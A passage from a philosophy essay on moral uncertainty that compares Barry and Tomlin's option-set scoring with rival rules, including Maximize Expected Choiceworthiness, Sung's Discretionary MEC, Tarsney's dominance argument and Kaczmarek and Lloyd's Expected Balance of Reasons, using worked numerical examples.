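For some options, losing one out of a hundred may be less of a restriction than losing one out of two, and so deserve a smaller penalty. But a choice of hospitals does not make up for having to continue a pregnancy. Barry and Tomlin themselves write that theories supporting a pro-choice position value the choice of whether to end the pregnancy.

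Voting methods for moral uncertainty face a similar difficulty. For theories that cannot be compared on a common scale, MacAskill proposed the Borda rule, which gives options points according to their rank. Tarsney (2019) objects that this rule has a problem with how one individuates options, and notes that MacAskill tries to solve it with a measure. One could similarly weight the options when averaging a set, so that dividing one option into 99 versions would also divide its weight. But someone would first have to decide how much weight each option should have.

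Another remedy is to score a set by its worst member on each theory instead of its average. A grave wrong would then count fully however many harmless options the set also contained. This would still give the right answer about the thousand minor wrongs and the one terrible wrong. In Barry and Tomlin's main example, (AB) would still score highest, with −1.6 against −6 for (A) and −8 for (ABC). But the tie between (DE) and (DF) would remain, and a set with one grave wrong would score the same as a set in which every option was equally grave. The latter may be acceptable in a rule about permissibility, because anyone who may choose freely from a set may choose its worst member.

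## MacAskill and Ord's rule, and later attempts to leave the agent a choice

The most prominent rule for moral uncertainty is Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC), which William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2020). An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the overall strength of the reasons for choosing it. For each option, the agent multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results. She then chooses an option with the highest total. Kaczmarek and Lloyd quote MacAskill and Ord's condition that the agent must be able to compare choiceworthiness across the theories.

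Barry and Tomlin's 2016 paper argues against Lockhart and Ross, not MacAskill and Ord. It thanks MacAskill but cites neither him nor Ord. MacAskill had already defended MEC at length in *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), but he set aside theories that allow supererogation, and Barry and Tomlin's case against scoring single options depends mostly on those theories.

In the thesis, an option is permissible on a theory only if no other option is more choiceworthy. MacAskill and colleagues use the same definition throughout their book, except in a subsection on supererogation. This brings MEC very close to Minimize Expected Impermissibility (MEI). If an act is wrong to the extent that it falls short of the most choiceworthy option, its expected wrongfulness is the expected choiceworthiness of doing the best thing on every theory minus the act's own expected choiceworthiness. The first quantity is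 the same for every option, so the option with the least expected wrongfulness also has the greatest expected choiceworthiness, and the two rules always agree. Barry and Tomlin's objections to MEI therefore apply to MEC as well, at least on this definition.

### Choice only by coincidence

MEC permits several options only when they tie for the highest expected choiceworthiness. In the Giving case, suppose for simplicity that Sue must either keep all of her $30,000 or give it all away. She has 99% credence in a common-sense theory that permits both and 1% credence in Singer's view. MEC's verdict depends on how the common-sense theory ranks the two options.

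If giving is at least as choiceworthy as keeping the money on that theory, she must give. If keeping the money is better by 1 unit on that theory, because her own interests count too, she must keep it if giving is better by less than 99 units on Singer's view, and give it away if giving is better by more than 99. She has a choice only if the difference is exactly 99. Kaczmarek and Lloyd object that such freedom is a coincidence, and that it does not become more common as the agent grows more confident that morality leaves her free.

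Sung reports that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer accounts of supererogation on which a heroic act and its merely permissible alternative are equally choiceworthy. If the heroic act were more choiceworthy, MEC would require it even of someone certain that it was optional. Treating the two as equal avoids this result, but any credence in a theory that requires the heroic act then breaks the tie.

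### Two replies on demandingness

Sung illustrates the problem with a case called Burning Building. An agent can save two people from a fire, but only by dying. She is nearly certain that she is not required to save them, but has a small credence in act utilitarianism, which requires it. MEC seems to require her to die. Sung cites Barry and Tomlin among those who have found MEC too demanding, but does not discuss option sets.

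One of the book's two replies is that the objection counts demandingness twice, once in the agent's credences and again in judging MEC. Barry and Tomlin say this is also MacAskill and Ord's main criticism of Evaluating Option Sets, and they refer readers to the answer in their 2016 paper, which includes the analogy of the two professors. Sung answers that people have separate intuitions about what morality demands and about what it can demand of someone in doubt. A person could reject a moral theory because it required the impossible, and reject a rule for uncertain agents for the same reason, without counting anything twice.

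This answers the charge of double counting, but the comparison with impossible demands is imperfect. Nobody can do the impossible, whatever she believes, whereas how much a rule may require of an uncertain agent presumably depends on how demanding she thinks morality is. That favours a rule that gives more latitude to agents who are more confident in permissive theories, rather than a fixed limit on what any rule may require.

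The other reply is that choiceworthiness includes prudential reasons, which concern the agent's own interests. Her reasons to stay alive may outweigh a small credence in act utilitarianism, in which case MEC does not require her to enter the building. But Sung points out that MEC then forbids her to enter it. Similarly, MEC would require someone to refuse to donate a kidney to her dying sibling, even though she is nearly certain that both donating and refusing are permissible. In the Giving case, whenever Sue's interests are strong enough for MEC to permit her to keep the money, MEC also forbids a gift that she is certain is permissible.

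One could say that the heroic act is irrational but not wrong. Sung replies that MEC is meant to describe what a rational person who cares about morality would do, and that it would be odd if such a person could never give up her life for two others.

### Letting the agent set the weight

Sung proposes Discretionary MEC, under which the agent decides how much her own interests count, from nothing up to the full weight MEC gives them. An option is permissible if it has the highest expected choiceworthiness under at least one weight in this range. In Burning Building, the agent may stay outside, which is best if her interests get full weight, or go in, which is best if they get none. The idea is that people have special authority over their own interests, so those interests can excuse someone from a sacrifice without forbidding it.

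Horton and Ross hold a related view, on which an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility under some preference that the agent is permitted to have. Both proposals give the agent several permissible rankings of her options instead of one, and neither requires her to score sets of options.

Discretionary MEC still forbids some heroic acts. In a variation on Burning Building, firefighters will save a trapped man, but he will lose both legs before they reach him. The agent can prevent this only by suffering a worse injury herself. Act utilitarianism forbids the rescue because it would increase the total harm. If the agent is otherwise certain that she may do as she likes, a small credence in act utilitarianism rules out the rescue, even if she ignores her own interests.

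Sung considers letting the agent give her own interests negative weight, but worries that this is ad hoc. The agent might instead have some credence in Selfless Utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare except the agent's. Suppose she can give up 6 units of welfare to provide a stranger with 5. The sacrifice scores −1 on act utilitarianism and +5 on Selfless Utilitarianism, so she may make it if her credence in Selfless Utilitarianism is at least a fifth of her credence in act utilitarianism. If the stranger would gain only 1 unit, the scores are −5 and +1, and her credence in Selfless Utilitarianism would have to be at least five times her credence in act utilitarianism. Sung thinks it is not so implausible to forbid sacrifices that achieve so little.

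Evaluating Option Sets does not need Selfless Utilitarianism here. The agent's main theory permits her either to attempt the rescue or to stay outside, and it can give a low score to a set that leaves out the rescue. A large enough penalty outweighs her small credence in act utilitarianism.

The two rules also differ over choices that matter to people for reasons other than self-interest. For the manager who must either lay off one of two employees or resign, resigning is the only option certain to be permissible. Under Discretionary MEC, she may stay and lay someone off if resigning would make her sufficiently worse off. But if she had an equally good job offer elsewhere, she would have to resign. Under Barry and Tomlin's rule, she could object to having to resign even if resigning made her no worse off, because she thinks people should be free to choose their own careers.

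### Tarsney's argument from dominance

Tarsney reaches a demanding conclusion without calculating expected values. Suppose you can spend $500 on a television or donate it to GiveDirectly, a charity. You are sure that donating is either obligatory or supererogatory, but you don't know which. You have more reason to donate than to buy the television if donating is obligatory, and at least as much reason if it is supererogatory. Donating therefore dominates buying the television, and Tarsney concludes that you are rationally required to donate.

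The argument assumes that the reasons for a supererogatory act are, all things considered, at least as strong as the reasons for its alternative. Tarsney supports this by arguing that people unreservedly admire someone who gives away 5% of her pay, and do not think her slightly foolish for neglecting her own interests.

The argument fails if the agent has any credence in a view on which the two options are incomparable. Tarsney cannot ignore such views, because a dominance principle that ignored them could produce cyclic preferences. One theory might rank O above P, another P above Q, and a third Q above O, and on each theory the remaining option might be incomparable to the other two. The agent would then have to prefer O to P, P to Q, and Q to O.

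How much you must give depends on when giving more might be worse overall, for instance because you would neglect your family. Tarsney thinks that an American family living on $60,000 a year could give at least $1,000 without that risk. The argument also applies to the choice between charities. A billionaire who gives $1,000,000 a year to an art museum would have to give it to a health programme in a poor country instead, if she is sure that this would be at least as choiceworthy and thinks it might be obligatory.

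Tarsney does not cite Barry and Tomlin, but they disagree about what follows when one option dominates another. Barry and Tomlin can accept that, on every theory Sue takes seriously, giving the money away is at least as good as keeping it. They deny that she must therefore give it away, because neither option set dominates the other. Singer's theory favours the set that contains only giving, while the laxer theory favours the set that contains both options. Sue therefore has to weigh the two sets against each other, and her credence in each theory matters again.

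Tarsney's requirement is also one of rationality, while Barry and Tomlin are primarily concerned with a moral "ought". Tarsney argues that even if morality must not be too demanding, there is no obvious reason for rationality to be as lenient, since its standards come from consistency. So, given her beliefs, it could be morally permissible but irrational for Sue to keep her money. If Barry and Tomlin's rule is read as being about rationality too, the conflict is sharper, and Tarsney seems to have the stronger case, because Sue loses nothing that matters on either theory by giving. The laxer theory's objection is to a moral requirement to give, and a rational requirement does not obviously restrict her in the same way.

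Tarsney allows one important exception. Some people believe it can be rational to choose an option even when there is more reason to choose another. Anyone with more than 50% credence in such a view should disbelieve the dominance principle. Tarsney finds the view implausible, and suggests the principle might apply to people whether or not they believe it.

### Reasons that permit without requiring

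Kaczmarek and Lloyd reply to both MEC and Tarsney that choiceworthiness is not a single quantity. They give each option two numbers. Requiring strength measures how strongly the reasons for an option count towards making it required, and justifying strength measures how strongly they count towards making it permissible. An option is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative.

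In Kaczmarek and Lloyd's main example, Self Sacrifice, a runaway trolley will kill five strangers unless you put your legs in its path and lose them. You are split evenly between Singer's utilitarianism and Daniel Muñoz's view that you have a right against yourself not to be harmed. This right can justify refusing but cannot require it, because you can always waive the right. They suppose that on Muñoz's view you would have to make the sacrifice only if about ten people were in danger, so they give refusing a justifying strength of 10. In the table, the first number in each cell is requiring strength and the second is justifying strength.

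| Option | Muñoz's view (50%) | Singer's view (50%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 and 10 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 5.25 |
| Rescue | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

Their rule, Expected Balance of Reasons, applies the ordinary test for permissibility to the expected strengths. You may refuse because 5.25 is greater than 5, and you may rescue because 5 is greater than 0.5. If eight people are in danger, both strengths for rescuing rise to 8 and you may no longer refuse. But if Muñoz's view required the sacrifice only for a hundred people, refusing would have an expected justifying strength of 50.25, so you could refuse even with eight people in danger.

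MEI would require you to rescue the five, because rescuing has no expected wrongfulness and refusing has some. Refusing is permissible on Muñoz's view, but on Singer's it falls short by 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so its expected wrongfulness is 2.25.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd do not score option sets, but their numbers make it easy to do so. Suppose that having a choice has no value on Singer's view, and that the set containing only rescuing scores −K on Muñoz's view. This set's total is −0.5K. The set with both options averages −2.25 on Singer's view, for a total of −1.125. You may therefore do either if K is greater than 2.25. With eight people in danger, K must be greater than 3.75.

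K should presumably shrink as more people are in danger, because Muñoz's view comes closer to requiring the rescue. If K is 10 minus the number of people, it is 5 with five people and 2 with eight, and in both cases Barry and Tomlin's rule gives the same verdicts as Kaczmarek and Lloyd's Expected Balance of Reasons. The two rules differ only when six people are in danger, where Barry and Tomlin's would still let you refuse.

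Kaczmarek and Lloyd discuss the 2016 paper directly and mostly agree with it. They cite its points about latitude and MEI, and offer their own counterexample to MEI. In it, an agent has equal credence in two theories. The first permits both A and B, but gives A a requiring strength of 20 and B a requiring strength of 0. The second favours B by 11 to 10, and so permits only B. MEI requires B because B is certainly permissible, even though A has an expected requiring strength of 15 and B only 5.5. Expected Balance of Reasons permits both.

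Barry and Tomlin's rule can also permit both, but only if the first theory assigns a penalty of more than 0.5 to leaving the agent with B alone. If the theory strongly favours A but places no value on having a choice, their rule requires B, just as MEI does. Scoring sets can account for the value of having a choice, but not for how much better one permissible act is than another.

The two approaches also treat compromises differently. Suppose an agent is split evenly between a theory that requires D and a theory that requires F. Each of these options has a requiring and justifying strength of 10 on the theory that requires it and 0 on the other. A third option, E, has a justifying strength of 6 on both theories but no requiring strength. E is certainly wrong, but it has the lowest expected wrongfulness, 4 compared with 5 for D and F. If having a choice has no value on either theory, Barry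 and Tomlin's rule permits only E, while Expected Balance of Reasons permits all three. Kaczmarek and Lloyd find it somewhat surprising that their rule allows E, but they think the verdict is reasonably plausible because the agent is certain that moderately strong reasons count towards E's being permissible, while she has only 50% credence that any reasons favour D, and likewise for F. But because their rule permits all three, it sometimes lets the agent gamble on one theory when she could hedge.

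Kaczmarek and Lloyd's rule can also be far too permissive. Suppose that option J has strengths of 10 and 10 on two theories, while K has a requiring strength of −100 on both. The agent has 99.9% credence in the first theory, on which nothing justifies K, and 0.1% credence in the second, on which K has a justifying strength of 100,000. The expected justifying strength of K is 100, which is more than 10, so the rule permits her to choose it. Kaczmarek and Lloyd accept that many people will find this reckless, but reply that avoiding the result may create worse problems elsewhere, that the agent's strange credences may be at fault, and that K at least still counts as much worse than J on their rule.

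Evaluating Option Sets has a similar problem. On the first theory, K falls short of permissibility by 10, so the set containing both options averages −5. The agent may choose K if the second theory's penalty for requiring J is greater than 4,995. Barry and Tomlin place no upper limit on such penalties, so a theory that the agent considers almost certainly false could make a probably wrong option permissible if its penalty for restricting choice is large enough.

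### Do institutions need a range of options?

Barry and Tomlin keep their method in their later chapter on the criminal law, although they describe it in words and do not restate the five principles. They also retell the hospital case, with a man called Richard in place of Sue, and make its point more precise. Richard values the option of ending his life only because he could also choose not to. He values this particular combination of options, and a rule could not capture that by counting the options in a set.

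Barry and Tomlin also doubt that their method is much use when a state decides what to criminalise. Their reason is that a theory that requires too much of a person leaves her little room to shape her own life, but institutions, as Thomas Nagel put it, "don't have their own lives to lead". Barry and Tomlin leave open whether a political community should have some freedom to shape itself through its laws.

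Without a concern for the legislature's own range of options, their method gives much the same results as an expected-value rule. Suppose a legislator thinks that abortion might be permissible and that criminalising permissible conduct would be seriously wrong. She also thinks that even if abortion is wrong, the state may criminalise it but need not. Leaving it legal is then certainly permissible, so under an expected-value rule she may not criminalise it if she has any doubt that it is wrong. Caution thus counts against a ban, just as it counts against an individual's having an abortion. If she thought instead that the state would do wrong by tolerating a serious wrong, she would have to weigh the two risks against each other. In either case, she should consider how much a ban would restrict the choices of the people subject to it.
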